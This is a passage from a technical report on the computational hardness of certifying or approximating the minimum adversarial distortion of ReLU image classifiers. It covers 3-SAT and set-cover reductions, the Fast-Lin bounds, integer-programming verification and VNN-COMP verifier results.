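If the formula is satisfiable, a satisfying assignment has g = m/3 and F = 1/6, so it is an adversarial point. Its distance from the centre is 1/2 in ℓ∞, v/2 in ℓ1 and √v/2 in ℓ2. If the formula is unsatisfiable, g is at most (m − 1)/3 everywhere, so F is at most −1/6 and there is no adversarial point at any distance. For the two eight-clause formulas, a point is adversarial if g exceeds 2.5, which lies between (m − 1)/3 = 7/3 and m/3 = 8/3.

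Suppose a polynomial-time algorithm had a finite approximation factor α in ℓ∞. For a satisfiable formula, its certified lower bound would be at most 1/2. For an unsatisfiable one, r0 is infinite, so the bound, which is at least r0/α, would be infinite too. Checking whether the bound exceeds 1/2 would then solve 3-SAT. The same argument works in every other norm, with the distances above in place of 1/2, however fast α grows with the size of the network.

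Unlike the set-cover theorem, this argument doesn't need the PCP theorem. No adversarial point exists if every assignment leaves at least one clause false, so the NP-completeness of ordinary 3-SAT is enough. Wurm's 3-SAT network, described earlier, would also work. With on/off inputs it counts the satisfied clauses, and its output at the centre is 0, so we could set the threshold at m − 1/2.

### When an adversarial point always exists

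The gap problem that Weng and colleagues define in their appendix includes networks with no adversarial point, because such a network has none within αr for any α. It is still fair to object that this result is about existence rather than approximation. If no adversarial point exists, r0 is infinite, and a certified lower bound of one million would be correct and perhaps all that anyone wanted.

A small change to the network removes the objection altogether. Add one input z, which starts at 0, and let

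F(x, z) = g(x̄) − m/3 + 1/6 + max(0, z − R),

for some large number R. Now there is always an adversarial point, and it is trivial to find. Whatever the formula, leaving x at the centre and raising z above R + m/2 − 1/6 makes F positive.

If the formula is satisfiable, r0 is still at most 1/2 in ℓ∞, because the attacker can leave z unchanged. If it is unsatisfiable, all terms except the last sum to at most −1/6, so z must exceed R + 1/6 and r0 is above R. With R = 1,000, the networks for the two eight-clause formulas have minimum distortions of at most 1/2 and about 1,000.17, although the formulas differ in only one clause. An algorithm that approximates r0 within a factor of 2,000 could tell such pairs apart.

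In ℓ1 the two cases are v/2 and R, so the ratio is above 2R/v, and it is no smaller in the other ℓp norms with p ≥ 1. Writing R = 2^k takes only k + 1 binary digits, so for any fixed c, a polynomial-time reduction can use R = 2^(N^c), where N is the number of ReLU units. Therefore, if P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee even a factor exponential in the number of units. The set-cover proof rules out factors only up to about ln n, which is roughly 14 for a million elements.

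A finite factor can be guaranteed in ℓ1 or ℓ∞ when an adversarial point exists and F is negative at the given input. In that case, r0 is the optimum of a linear program whose coefficients come from the network's weights. This optimum has polynomially many digits, so it lies between 2^(−p(M)) and 2^(p(M)), where M is the number of bits in the network's description and p is a fixed polynomial. An algorithm that always returned 2^(−p(M)) would therefore have a finite factor, but its output would have no practical use because it would give almost no information about r0.

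The input z moves far outside the range of an image pixel, but we can modify the construction to keep all inputs between 0 and 1. We replace each x by 1/2 + R(x − 1/2) before clamping it, and we replace the last term by m·max(0, 2z − 1). A satisfying assignment is now only 1/(2R) away in ℓ∞. If the formula is unsatisfiable, the attacker has to raise z above 1/2, and raising it to 1 always works. The network now uses a steep slope instead of a large number, and the ratio between the unsatisfiable and satisfiable distances is still more than R.

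The 3-SAT network also supplies the proof for ℓ∞ that the claim in the survey by Li, Xie and Li was missing.

### The same conclusion with one hidden layer

The clamp gives the 3-SAT network a second hidden layer. Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024) built a network with only one in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*. (This is the earlier title of the paper whose hardness result for one hidden layer and one output is in the section on depth.) They build it from a graph whose edges have whole-number weights, some negative. They prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether the nodes can be divided into two groups so that the weights of the edges between the groups add up to more than zero. The proof is a reduction from another graph problem about cuts.

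Each node i gets an input x_i, and the network computes

φ(x) = Σ w_ij |x_i − x_j|,

where the sum runs over the edges and w_ij is the weight of the edge between i and j. Since |a| = max(0, a) + max(0, −a), this takes two ReLU units per edge. Froese and colleagues show that φ is positive somewhere exactly when the graph has a division with positive weight. They do not discuss distortion, but their network gives an exact formula for it, which we can prove in a few lines.

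Let F(x) = φ(x) − 1, and let the given input be all zeros, where F = −1. Let W be the largest total weight between the two groups over all divisions. W is at least 0, because putting all the nodes in one group leaves no edges between groups. Then in ℓ∞

r0 = 1/(2W),

and r0 is infinite if W = 0.

Each threshold t splits the nodes into two groups, those with x_i > t and the rest. The thresholds that separate nodes i and j form an interval of length |x_i − x_j|, so φ(x) is the integral over t of the weight between the two groups. If every input is within r of zero, only thresholds between −r and r can separate any nodes. The weight between the groups is at most W, so φ(x) is at most 2rW. Taking a division with weight W and setting the inputs to r in one group and −r in the other gives exactly 2rW. Since φ must exceed 1 at an adversarial point, r must exceed 1/(2W).

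In a triangle with nodes a, b and c, where edge ab has weight 1 and edges ac and bc have weight −1, no division has positive weight, so r0 is infinite. If the weight of bc is changed to 1, separating b from the other two nodes gives a total weight of 2, and r0 drops to 1/4.

Because the weights are whole numbers, W is either 0 or at least 1, and r0 is either infinite or at most 1/2. So no finite factor can be guaranteed at this depth either, unless P = NP. Adding the unit max(0, z − R) keeps the network at one hidden layer and makes r0 finite here too. When W = 0, r0 is exactly R + 1.

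The negative weights are essential. If all weights are positive, finding W is a weighted version of MAX-CUT, the easily approximated problem from the first section. With a total edge weight of T, the best division has a weight between T/2 and T, so r0 lies between 1/(2T) and 1/T. This makes 1/(2T) a certified lower bound within a factor of two of r0, with no search needed. Minimum adversarial distortion can be as easy to approximate as MAX-CUT on one family of networks and become impossible to approximate when some signs change.

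Having few inputs does not make the problem much easier. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, a later paper by Froese, Grillo, Hertrich and Stargalla, gives a one-hidden-layer network for the problem of deciding whether a graph with nodes of k colours has a clique containing one node of each colour. The network has only k inputs, one per colour, and the value of each input selects a node of that colour. The network adds 1 for each input that equals a node's number, and 1 for each pair of inputs whose sum equals the sum of an edge's two node numbers. (The nodes are numbered so that no two edges have the same sum.) The maximum output is k + k(k − 1)/2 if the clique exists and at least 1 lower if it does not.

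The paper uses this network to show that approximating the largest output within any factor is hard even when the number of inputs is small. Subtracting k + k(k − 1)/2 − 1/2 from the output turns this into a result about distortion, because the output at the origin is then negative and an adversarial point exists exactly when the clique does. The paper's lower bound quoted earlier, which rules out a running time of ρ(d)·M^o(d) under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, therefore also applies to every finite approximation factor. In the worst case, approximating saves very little time compared with solving every linear region exactly.

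### What set cover still adds

Theorem 3.1 is far from the strongest statement that holds for ReLU networks in general, even in the ℓ1 norm for which Weng and colleagues proved it. Like the set-cover networks, the 3-SAT network with the input z always has an adversarial point that is easy to find, so this property does not make set cover special.

The set-cover proof also shows hardness for monotone networks, in which raising a feature can only raise the score. The 3-SAT gap cannot occur in these networks. Bisection finds their minimum ℓ∞ distortion, which is also a certified lower bound on the minimum ℓ1 distortion and is never off by more than a factor of d. So for monotone networks, the set-cover proof rules out at least the approximation factors up to (1 − ε) ln n for polynomial-time algorithms if P ≠ NP, while bisection quickly achieves a factor of d.

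In ℓ0 the extra input z is no use, because changing z alone counts as a single change. Several extra inputs together do work. Let there be K of them, all starting at 0, with clamped values z̄_1 to z̄_K, and replace the term max(0, z − R) by

m·max(0, z̄_1 + … + z̄_K − K + 1).

This is positive only if all K extra inputs are above zero, and it equals m when they are all 1, which is enough to flip the decision. For a satisfiable formula, r0 is at most v. For an unsatisfiable one, r0 is K, because changing x doesn't help the attacker and only adds to the count of changed inputs. The ratio of the unsatisfiable value to the satisfiable one is therefore at least K/v. With 1,000 variables and a billion extra inputs, K/v is a million.

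Taking K = v^c for a large fixed c brings the ratio close to d, the number of inputs. So for every ε > 0, approximating the count to within a factor of d^(1 − ε) is NP-hard, even given an adversarial point. This factor is nearly the largest possible, because any adversarial point is within a factor of d of the minimum. Hardness in ℓ0 therefore also extends beyond the logarithmic factor from set cover, except where monotonicity rules out this construction.

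The same network gives a large gap in ℓ1 without large numbers. The minimum ℓ1 distortion is at most v/2 in one case and more than K − 1 in the other, and no weight is larger than m.

### Random noise on the weights

Soltanalian designed the 3-SAT network to test whether a little random noise in the weights makes hard instances of exact verification easy. It might, because hard networks often seem to depend on weights that match exactly. Something similar happens with the simplex method for linear programming, which takes exponential time on some carefully built inputs but polynomial time on average after small random changes to any input.

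In Soltanalian's model, an adversary chooses a network with weights and biases between −1 and 1. Each weight and bias then receives independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, is rounded to a fixed number of binary digits, and is clipped to lie between −2 and 2. The verifier must decide correctly, for every noisy network, whether the output stays at or below a threshold throughout the unit box. Only the verifier's running time is averaged over the noise. For the 3-SAT network, the unit box is the ℓ∞ ball of radius 1/2 around the centre, so the verifier's task is also the exact robustness question at that radius.

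BPP is the class of yes/no problems that a polynomial-time algorithm with access to random bits can answer correctly with probability at least 2/3 on every input. Most researchers expect that BPP does not contain all of NP. By the main theorem, no exact verifier runs in expected polynomial time on every noisy instance unless BPP contains all of NP. This holds even for σ = 2^(−11), about 0.0005, and for networks with one hidden layer in which each hidden unit has at most three inputs.

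A single false clause changes the maximum output by 1/3, which is too little for this proof because the combined effect of the noise grows with the number of weights. Soltanalian therefore starts from Johan Håstad's theorem that it is NP-hard to distinguish satisfiable formulas from formulas in which every assignment leaves at least a tenth of the clauses false. The maximum output is m/3 for the satisfiable formulas and at most 0.3m for the others. A threshold halfway between these values, at 19m/60, leaves a margin of m/60 in each case.

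Next comes a bound on how much the noise can move the output at any point of the box. Changing one weight or bias by some amount moves the output by at most twice that amount, and often less, and these multipliers add up to at most 23m over the whole network. The average absolute size of the noise is about 0.8σ. The average of the total bound is therefore at most about 0.009m, which is safely below the margin of 0.0167m. Because the noise terms are independent, their total rarely strays far from its average, and the probability that the noisy network has the same answer as the original is at least

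1 − e^(−m/8).

For 64 clauses, the smallest number in the proof, this is above 0.9996.

The rest of the proof turns a fast verifier into a randomised algorithm for 3-SAT. The algorithm builds the network, adds noise and runs the verifier, stopping it after 100 times its expected running time. It can give a wrong answer because the noise changes the answer, because the verifier runs out of time, or because a computer can only sample Gaussian noise approximately. The last two causes each add at most 1/100 to the probability of error, and the total stays well below 1/3.

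Soltanalian illustrates the effect of the growing margin by joining copies of the eight-clause networks. If every copy contributes to the margin, the noise level at which the bound guarantees the answer half of the time barely changes, from 0.00115 for one copy to 0.00113 for 128. If only one copy contains the unsatisfiable formula, that noise level falls to 0.0000085 at 128 copies.

The networks tolerate more noise than the bound guarantees. When the noisy networks were solved exactly at σ = 0.042, the answer stayed the same in 69.5% of cases with one copy and 99.1% with 128. At σ = 0.063, adding copies no longer brought the rate close to 100%, because the noise systematically shifted the maximum output in one direction and more copies only increased the shift.

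Wurm considers weight changes chosen by an adversary rather than by chance. Deciding whether some choice within small given ranges leads to an unsafe output is then complete for a class called the existential theory of the reals, which contains NP and is probably larger. This holds even for networks without ReLUs, because the unknown weights of one layer multiply those of the next.

Soltanalian's theorem is about exact verification of networks that an adversary has designed, so it does not predict how long a verifier takes on a trained network. It also does not rule out fast algorithms for monotone networks, networks with a fixed number of inputs, or networks where few units can switch between on and off.

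The theorem also does not cover approximate distortion or the set-cover network. The proof that no factor can be guaranteed relies on a clamp that is perfectly flat beyond 1. With noise on its weights, the clamp would keep rising or falling slightly, and a distant enough input might flip the decision even when the formula is unsatisfiable. The noise model also keeps every weight and bias between −2 and 2, which excludes the large number R.

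## Trained image classifiers: how far apart the computable bounds are

Researchers usually cannot compute the minimum adversarial distortion r0 of a trained image classifier, so they bracket it between a certified lower bound r and the distance A to the nearest adversarial point that an attack finds. Since r ≤ r0 ≤ A, the ratio A/r is at least r0/r, the quantity that an approximation factor limits.

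For example, if r = 2 and A = 10, then r0 is between one and five times the certified bound. The ratio of 5 is specific to one network and one image, and could be larger or smaller for another image.

### Fast-Lin

Fast-Lin is one of the two fast algorithms that Weng and colleagues published alongside the theorem. For a given radius ε, it computes a range from l to u for each ReLU's input. If the range is entirely positive or entirely negative, the ReLU is linear there and needs no approximation. If l is negative and u is positive, Fast-Lin replaces the ReLU with two parallel lines of slope u/(u − l). The lower line passes through the origin, and the upper line meets the ReLU at both ends of the range. For example, with l = −1 and u = 3, the lines are 0.75z and 0.75z + 0.75, and max(0, z) lies between them. The algorithm works forward layer by layer and bounds the network's output between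 two linear functions of the input. The same formula as for a network with no hidden layer then gives the largest output that these functions allow within radius ε. If that value rules out a change of decision, ε is a certified lower bound, and a binary search finds the largest ε that passes.

For the two-input network from the first section, F = max(0, y1) + max(0, y2) − 1, Fast-Lin's upper lines give a certified radius below r0 in ℓ1 but not in ℓ∞. At radius ε both inputs range from −ε to ε, so each upper line is (y + ε)/2 and F is at most (y1 + y2)/2 + ε − 1. In ℓ1, y1 + y2 is at most ε, so the bound on F is 1.5ε − 1 and Fast-Lin certifies a radius of 2/3, while r0 is 1. In ℓ∞, y1 + y2 can reach 2ε, so the bound is 2ε − 1 and the certified radius is 1/2, which equals r0.

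On some networks the bound is arbitrarily poor. The following example is not in the paper. Let

F(y, z) = max(0, y) − max(0, y) − 1 + max(0, z − R),

with R above 2. The two ReLUs that read y cancel, so only z can flip the decision, and r0 is R + 1. But Fast-Lin bounds each ReLU separately. It uses the upper line (y + ε)/2 for the one with a plus sign and the lower line y/2 for the one with a minus sign, so it can only prove that F is at most ε/2 − 1, and it stops at ε = 2. With R = 1,000, r0 is about 500 times the certified bound. We could simply delete the two cancelling units, but the same kind of loss occurs less visibly whenever units that rise and fall together reach the output with opposite signs.

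### The measurements from 2018

Weng and colleagues tested their algorithms on networks for MNIST, a dataset of small handwritten digits, and for CIFAR. For each network, they took 100 random test images and picked a random wrong class for each. They measured how far the image had to move before the network scored that class above the correct one. The distance to the nearest wrong class can be smaller than this but not larger.

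Reluplex could still compute the exact minimum ℓ∞ distortion on two very small MNIST networks with 20 units per layer. For the two-layer network, the average exact distortion was 0.07765 and the average Fast-Lin lower bound was 0.0309, a ratio of 2.5. For the three-layer network, the values were 0.06824 and 0.0229, a ratio of 3.0. The average distances found by attacks were 4% and 19% above the exact values, so most of the gap between the attack distances and the Fast-Lin bounds came from the bounds being too low.

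These are ratios of averages, whereas an approximation factor bounds the worst case. A ratio of averages is a weighted average of the individual ratios, so at least one of the 100 images must have had a ratio of 2.5 or more on the two-layer network, and some may have had a much larger one.

Reluplex was infeasible for MNIST networks with 100 or more neurons, so for larger networks the paper gives only a bracket. The table compares the average attack distance with the better average bound from the paper's two fast algorithms. (The other algorithm, Fast-Lip, bounds how quickly the output can change as the input moves.)

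| Network | ℓ1 attack distance | ℓ1 certified bound | ℓ1 ratio | ℓ∞ ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers | 17.26 | 5.10 | 3.4 | 4.2 |
| MNIST, 3 layers | 17.80 | 2.60 | 6.8 | 6.7 |
| MNIST, 4 layers | 17.20 | 1.58 | 10.9 | 15.8 |
| CIFAR, 5 layers | 21.64 | 1.19 | 18.2 | 13.8 |
| CIFAR, 6 layers | 17.16 | 0.72 | 23.8 | 20.7 |
| CIFAR, 7 layers | 22.18 | 0.86 | 25.7 | 16.3 |

A slower method based on linear programming raised the ℓ1 bound for the three-layer MNIST network to 2.92, which lowers the ratio to 6.1. It did worse than Fast-Lip on the two-layer network and took too long to run on the deeper networks.

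On MNIST the attack distance hardly changes with depth, while the certified bound falls by a factor of three. We would expect this if the slack accumulates, since loose ranges in one layer produce looser ranges in the next. We can't prove from the table that it does, though, because r0 was unknown for these networks, and the attacks may have missed closer adversarial points in the deeper ones.

### Why the comparison with ln N settles nothing

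These networks have from one or two thousand to a little over ten thousand units, so ln N is between about 7 and 9.4. The ℓ1 ratios are below that range for the two shallowest networks and above it for the other four, but neither result is evidence for or against the theorem.

A small ratio on trained networks is compatible with the theorem because an algorithm can do well on every digit classifier and still fail on set-cover networks. No finite experiment could refute the theorem, because for any finite list of network-image pairs, a program can store r0 for each pair and look it up instantly, which gives an approximation factor of 1.

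A large ratio doesn't confirm the theorem either. The attack may have stopped far from the nearest adversarial point, in which case r0/r is much smaller than A/r. Even if r0 were 26 times the Fast-Lin bound, this would show only that Fast-Lin is weak on that network. Another polynomial-time algorithm might do better.

If P ≠ NP, the 3-SAT networks in the previous section rule out every finite approximation factor for ReLU networks in general, so every fast algorithm has ratios far above ln N on some instances. Whether trained classifiers are among those instances is an empirical question.

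### Exact distortions from integer programming

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, computed r0 exactly by writing the network as a mixed integer program, a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each ReLU that might be either on or off gets a variable a, which must be 0 or 1. If z is the value entering the ReLU and lies between l and u, the output v must satisfy

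- v ≥ 0 and v ≥ z,
- v ≤ u·a,
- v ≤ z − l(1 − a).

With a = 0 these conditions force v = 0, and with a = 1 they force v = z. If a can take fractional values, the program becomes a linear program, which is quick to solve but gives only a lower bound on r0. For example, when l = −1, u = 3 and z = 0, the true output is 0, but setting a = 1/4 allows an output of 0.75, the value of Fast-Lin's upper line at that point. Allowing fractional covers likewise makes set cover easier to solve but can make its answer too small.

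On small MNIST networks, this method was two to three orders of magnitude faster than Reluplex. The exact values confirmed that the certificates were loose. In ℓ∞, the best certified bound was less than half of r0, and the gap grew with depth. The method also handles ℓ1, which takes one extra variable per input for the absolute change and no extra integer variables.

For larger networks, Tjeng and colleagues fixed a radius and asked whether an adversarial point existed within it. For one MNIST classifier with 4,804 ReLUs, they answered this for every test image at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1. An adversarial point existed for 4.38% of the images, counting those the network already misclassified. A strong attack had found one for 4.11%, and the best earlier certificates had shown only that the share was at most 5.82%.

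The largest network tested had 107,496 units and classified CIFAR-10 photographs. The solver reached its 20-minute time limit on only 0.31% of the images. That figure is low partly because the network misclassified 72.93% of the images without any attack, and those needed no search. Of the images it classified correctly, about 1.1% remained undecided. For an MNIST network with only 500 units, about 16% of the test set remained undecided. The number of ReLUs that could switch within the radius predicted the solving time better than the total number of ReLUs did.

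Training also changes how tight the certificates are. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) reports the ratio of attack distance to certified ℓ∞ bound for only ten MNIST images. The ratio was between 1.5 and 5 for networks with ordinary training or training against attacks, and below 1.5 for networks trained to optimise a linear-programming certificate. A linear program that required much more computation improved on the faster bounds, but not by enough to close the gap.

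### What verifiers decide now

Since 2020, an annual competition has compared neural-network verifiers on common hardware. Each instance consists of a network, a property to check and a time limit. For image classifiers, the property is usually that no image within a given region gets the wrong label. A tool scores by proving the property or finding a counterexample. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports 8 teams and 25 benchmarks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports 13 tools and 30 benchmarks.

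The main track in 2026 had 3,373 instances, with an average time limit of a little over two minutes. The winner, α,β-CROWN, decided 3,164 of them, or 94%, by proving 1,982 properties and finding 1,182 counterexamples. The second-place verifier, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding tool, decided 3,108.

α,β-CROWN starts from linear bounds of the same kind as Fast-Lin's, in the more general form that Zhang, Weng and colleagues gave them later in 2018. If the bounds don't decide an instance, the program picks an uncertain ReLU and considers two cases, one where its input is at least zero and one where it is at most zero. The ReLU is linear in each case, so the bounds become tighter. In the two-input example, splitting on both ReLUs gives four cases and raises the certified ℓ1 radius from 2/3 to the exact value of 1. With k uncertain ReLUs there can be 2^k cases, so the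 method is fast only when most cases are settled after a few splits.

Verifiers have improved greatly since Reluplex. One of the oldest benchmarks, ACAS Xu, consists of aircraft collision-avoidance networks, each with 300 ReLUs and five inputs. Verification originally took from seconds to days, and some instances never finished. In 2026, three tools decided all 186 instances with a limit of about two minutes per instance.

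One benchmark encodes 100 random 3-SAT formulas, each with up to 100 variables, as networks. It uses gates modelled on those in *Reluplex* and a second output that rejects fractional inputs. Four tools decided all 100 formulas. This doesn't conflict with NP-hardness, which concerns how running time grows with formula size, because these formulas are small.

Image classifiers were much harder than the rest. α,β-CROWN decided 803 of 1,003 instances, or 80%, in the eight main-track benchmarks that test image classifiers under changes to the input pixels. It decided 2,361 of the 2,370 other instances.

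| Image benchmark | Parameters per network | Decided by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs, VGG-16 | 138 million | 18 of 18 |
| Indoor scenes under camera movement | 0.5 to 7.4 million | 99 of 100 |
| TinyImageNet, residual network | 3.6 million | 177 of 200 |
| Digits and small photographs (CORA) | 0.6 or 1.1 million | 152 of 180 |
| CIFAR-100, residual networks | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
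| Traffic signs, binarised networks | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 36 of 45 |
| Networks trained for certification | Not stated | 38 of 60 |
| CIFAR-10, vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 of 200 |

The largest network in the table had every instance decided, and the smallest networks had the lowest share of instances decided. The properties also differ greatly between networks. Some VGG-16 properties let only a single pixel change, whereas the transformer properties let every pixel change by one brightness level out of 255. Transformers also contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLU.

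One tool, ACT, reported that all 200 transformer instances were robust. That result may be correct, but the proposers of this benchmark warn that it may fail to expose unsound verifiers, because they removed almost all instances with adversarial examples.

### How the selection of instances affects the share

The competition's 94% is not an estimate for trained networks in general. Nearly a third of the main track's instances come from one sentence-classification benchmark, whose networks have only 128 hidden units. The total time limit for a benchmark is meant to be six hours, which favours instances that a tool has a chance of finishing. Benchmark proposers also adapt networks to what verifiers can handle. For example, they made the vision transformers shallow and narrow, and replaced most of an object-detection network with a much smaller one. A benchmark enters the main track only if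 at least half of the competing teams vote for it.

For CIFAR-100 and the vision transformers, however, the proposers removed images that simple linear bounds could already certify, so the shares of 80% and 62% understate how many ordinary test images a verifier can decide.

Complete test sets avoid this problem. Before choosing the 60 instances of the benchmark on networks trained for certification, its proposer ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each of six networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. It timed out on 2,994 of the 60,000 instances, or 5%. As with Tjeng and colleagues, this figure makes the task look easier than it is, because misclassified images need no search. The six networks classified about 36,700 of the images correctly, and roughly 8% of these remained undecided. For one network the share was 17%. The networks were also trained to make certification succeed,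 so they are likely to be easier to verify than ordinary ones.

These results show that exact verification is feasible for many trained networks and inputs, despite NP-hardness. Each decision at a radius ε only shows whether r0 is above or below ε, so bracketing r0 requires running the verifier at several radii. If each radius is the geometric mean of the current lower and upper bounds, each decision reduces the ratio between them to its square root. Starting from 26, which is about the largest ℓ1 ratio of 2018, four decisions would reduce the ratio to 5.1, 2.3, 1.5 and then 1.2. If the verifier times out, the procedure stops early and the bounds stay where the last decision left them.

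A related approach fixes the radius and bounds the network's worst output within it, instead of bounding the distance. *E-Globe* (Li, Kazi and colleagues, 2026) tightens the upper and lower bounds until the gap between them is as small as the user requires or they already settle whether the network is robust at that radius. Its attack solves a nonlinear program that preserves the exact relation between each ReLU's input and output. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, this gave markedly tighter bounds than a standard gradient-based attack, over radii that varied by up to a factor of a thousand. A wide gap can therefore come from a weak attack as well as from a weak certificate.

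### Few tests in the norm of the theorem

The 2026 competition results don't update the ℓ1 ratios from 2018, because none of the benchmark descriptions mentions a limit on the ℓ1 size of a change. Most set a separate range for each input, as in ℓ∞. This is partly because the file format could not express linear constraints that combine several inputs until 2026, and an ℓ1 limit constrains the sum of the absolute changes to all inputs. A proposer could have worked around this by adding an output that computes the ℓ1 distance, using two ReLUs per input. The new version of the format removes the restriction, but all 24 benchmarks in the main track are still available in the old one.

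The ℓ0 norm, which counts changed pixels, receives more attention, and set cover gives the same logarithmic hardness for it. *FocusBranch* (2026) describes this norm as particularly challenging because the set of allowed changes is not convex, and notes that linear bounds alone are too loose when many pixels can change. An MNIST image has 784 pixels and therefore about 15.6 billion sets of four pixels, too many to check one at a time. Several earlier verifiers choose larger sets of pixels so that every set of four lies inside at least one of them. They let all the pixels in a larger set vary at once, which is an ordinary verification problem with a range for each input. If verification fails for a larger set, they divide it further. Finding a small collection of larger sets is also a covering problem, but it depends only on the number of pixels and the sizes of the sets, so one solution can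 be reused for every network and image of the same size.

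## How the hard instances differ from random and trained networks

Verifiers can answer most of the queries they are given about trained image classifiers, but unless P = NP, every polynomial-time algorithm approximates the minimum distortion poorly on some set-cover networks. The two kinds of network look very different, but only some of the differences cause the hardness. The rest are accidents of the original construction.

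### What the proof needs

The max–min network of Weng and colleagues has five features that a trained classifier usually lacks.

| Feature of the max–min network | Does the hardness depend on it? |
|---|---|
| Weights that copy a 0/1 membership table | Only approximately |
| Output that never falls when an input rises | No |
| Given input at a corner of the input range | No |
| Output of only −1/d at the given input | No |
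| Set system from a probabilistically checkable proof | Yes, or on another hard set system |

The one-hidden-layer network H also has the membership table in its weights, because the unit for element i adds up the inputs of exactly those sets that contain i. But the weights don't have to match the table exactly. The following argument for this is new to this report. Let H′ be a network made by changing the weights and constants of H, including those that are zero, so that the output changes by less than 1/8 whenever all inputs are between 0 and 1.

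Setting the inputs of a smallest cover to 1 gives H = 1/4, so H′ is still positive there and r0 is at most t0. In the other direction, if H′ is positive at y, then H(y) is above −1/8 and its penalties add up to less than 3/8. Every input is then either below 3/(8d) or above 1 − 3/(8d), and every c_i is above 5/8. The small inputs add up to less than 3/8, so each element must belong to a set with a large input, and those sets form a cover. The large inputs fall short of 1 by less than 3/(8d) in total. Therefore

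t0 − 3/(8d) ≤ r0 ≤ t0,

and rounding r0 up to a whole number still gives t0.

If every weight and constant changes by at most ε, the input to each hidden unit moves by at most (d + 1)ε. Multiplying by the output weights and adding everything up, the output moves by at most

ε(nd + 2n + 3d³ + 3d² + 1.5d + 1) + ε²(n + 2d)(d + 1).

In the three-set example, this allows changes of up to 0.0009 in every weight. The allowance shrinks as the network grows, to about 1/(8nd) when there are far more elements than sets, whereas the 3-SAT network tolerates a fixed noise level at every size. In both cases, the hard instances include networks with no zero weights. Ordinary training also leaves few exact zeros, because it starts from random weights and adjusts all of them. Some developers, however, restrict the weights to two values, as in the binarised traffic-sign networks of the verification competition.

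Monotonicity is also unnecessary, since H is not monotone. Image classifiers generally aren't monotone either. A bright pixel at the centre of a digit is evidence for an 8 and against a 0.

The given input can easily be moved from the corner of the box to its centre, where every u_j is 1/2, by replacing each y_j in H with 2(u_j − 1/2). A change in u_j then has twice the effect, so all distances halve and their ratios stay the same. In the three-set example, r0 falls from 1.9375 to about 0.97. A real image can be anywhere in the box, and an MNIST digit is at the edge of the range in most coordinates because its background pixels are exactly 0.

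The output of −1/d at the given input looks fragile, but on its own this number means little. Multiplying the whole network by d turns it into −1 without changing any decision. What matters is the output relative to how fast it can change. A network's Lipschitz constant K is the largest change in its output per unit of change in its input, measured in a stated norm. An adversarial point has to raise the output from F(x) to above 0, so

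r0 ≥ |F(x)|/K.

For the max–min network, K is 1 in ℓ1, because each t_j has slope 0 or 1 and max and min gates never increase the slope. The certificate is therefore 1/d, while r0 is (1 − 1/d)t0. In the three-set example, these are 1/3 and 4/3. The shorter max–min function, which has no threshold layer, outputs −1 at the origin and has the same K, so its certificate is 1 and its r0 is t0. Its margin is no longer small, but its certificate is still too low by a factor of t0, which is the number that is hard to compute.

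Verifiers can give wrong answers when margins are small. In *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) computed the exact r0 of some networks and then ran five verifiers at 0.999 times that radius, where no adversarial point exists. Limited numerical precision led several of them to report one.

### Random set systems are easy

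The set system is the one feature the proof needs. A random membership table would not work, as a short calculation (also new in this report) shows. The calculation uses a million elements and a thousand sets, with a fair coin flip deciding whether each set contains each element.

If 27 sets are chosen before looking at the table, a given element is missing from all of them with probability 2^−27, so the chance that they miss any of the million elements is below 0.8%. There is almost certainly no cover with 13 or fewer sets, because 13 given sets cover everything with probability below e^−122 and there are fewer than e^90 ways to choose them. So t0 is almost certainly between 14 and 27, and an algorithm that always answers 14 is within a factor of two without reading the table. The hardness theorem concerns factors up to ln n, which is 13.8 here.

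If the number of sets grows no faster than a power of n, both ends of this range are close to log₂ n for large n, and their ratio approaches 1. Dinur and Steurer's instances avoid this because finding a small cover means finding consistent answers across a question-and-answer game. A trained network can be hard for the same reason only if its weights contain this kind of structure, and irregular weights alone are not enough.

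### One gradient step on a random network

Random networks are a natural test case because training starts from them. The gradient of a network at x gives the slope of its output with respect to each input, and a gradient step moves x in the direction of the gradient or in the opposite direction.

Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, studied networks with one hidden layer, normally distributed first-layer weights and output weights of random sign. They scaled the input to have length √d, which is 28 for an MNIST image with 784 pixels. With high probability, the output and the length of the gradient are then of order 1. The gradient hardly changes within distances well below √d, so the network is almost linear there, and one gradient step of constant length flips the decision. For ReLU, the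 theorem requires somewhat more hidden units than inputs, but not exponentially many. A step along the sum of the signed weight vectors also works, so the direction need not depend on the image.

An earlier result by Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, covered deeper networks whose layers shrink, using many small steps. Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, extended the single-step theorem to any fixed depth and a wide range of layer widths. With probability at least 1 − δ, one gradient step flips the sign, and its length relative to x is at most

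c √(log(1/δ)/d),

where c depends on the depth. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, proved a similar result for random convolutional networks, the type most often used for images. A single step works with probability at least 0.95. Their proof needs smooth activation functions, which excludes ReLU, but they conjecture that the result holds for ReLU as well.

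A ReLU network can be almost linear over a region even when most of its units can switch there. In the one-hidden-layer model, a unit's input at x is standard normal, and a change of length 1 can move it by about 1 in either direction. So about 68% of the units are undecided over the ball of radius 1, meaning that they are on for some inputs in the ball and off for others. But when d = 784, any single change fixed in advance turns x by at most 1/28 of a radian, and a random unit switches with probability equal to that angle divided by π. Such a change therefore switches at most about 1.1% of the units, and their effects largely cancel.

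A gradient step can fail completely on H. Near the origin in the three-set example,

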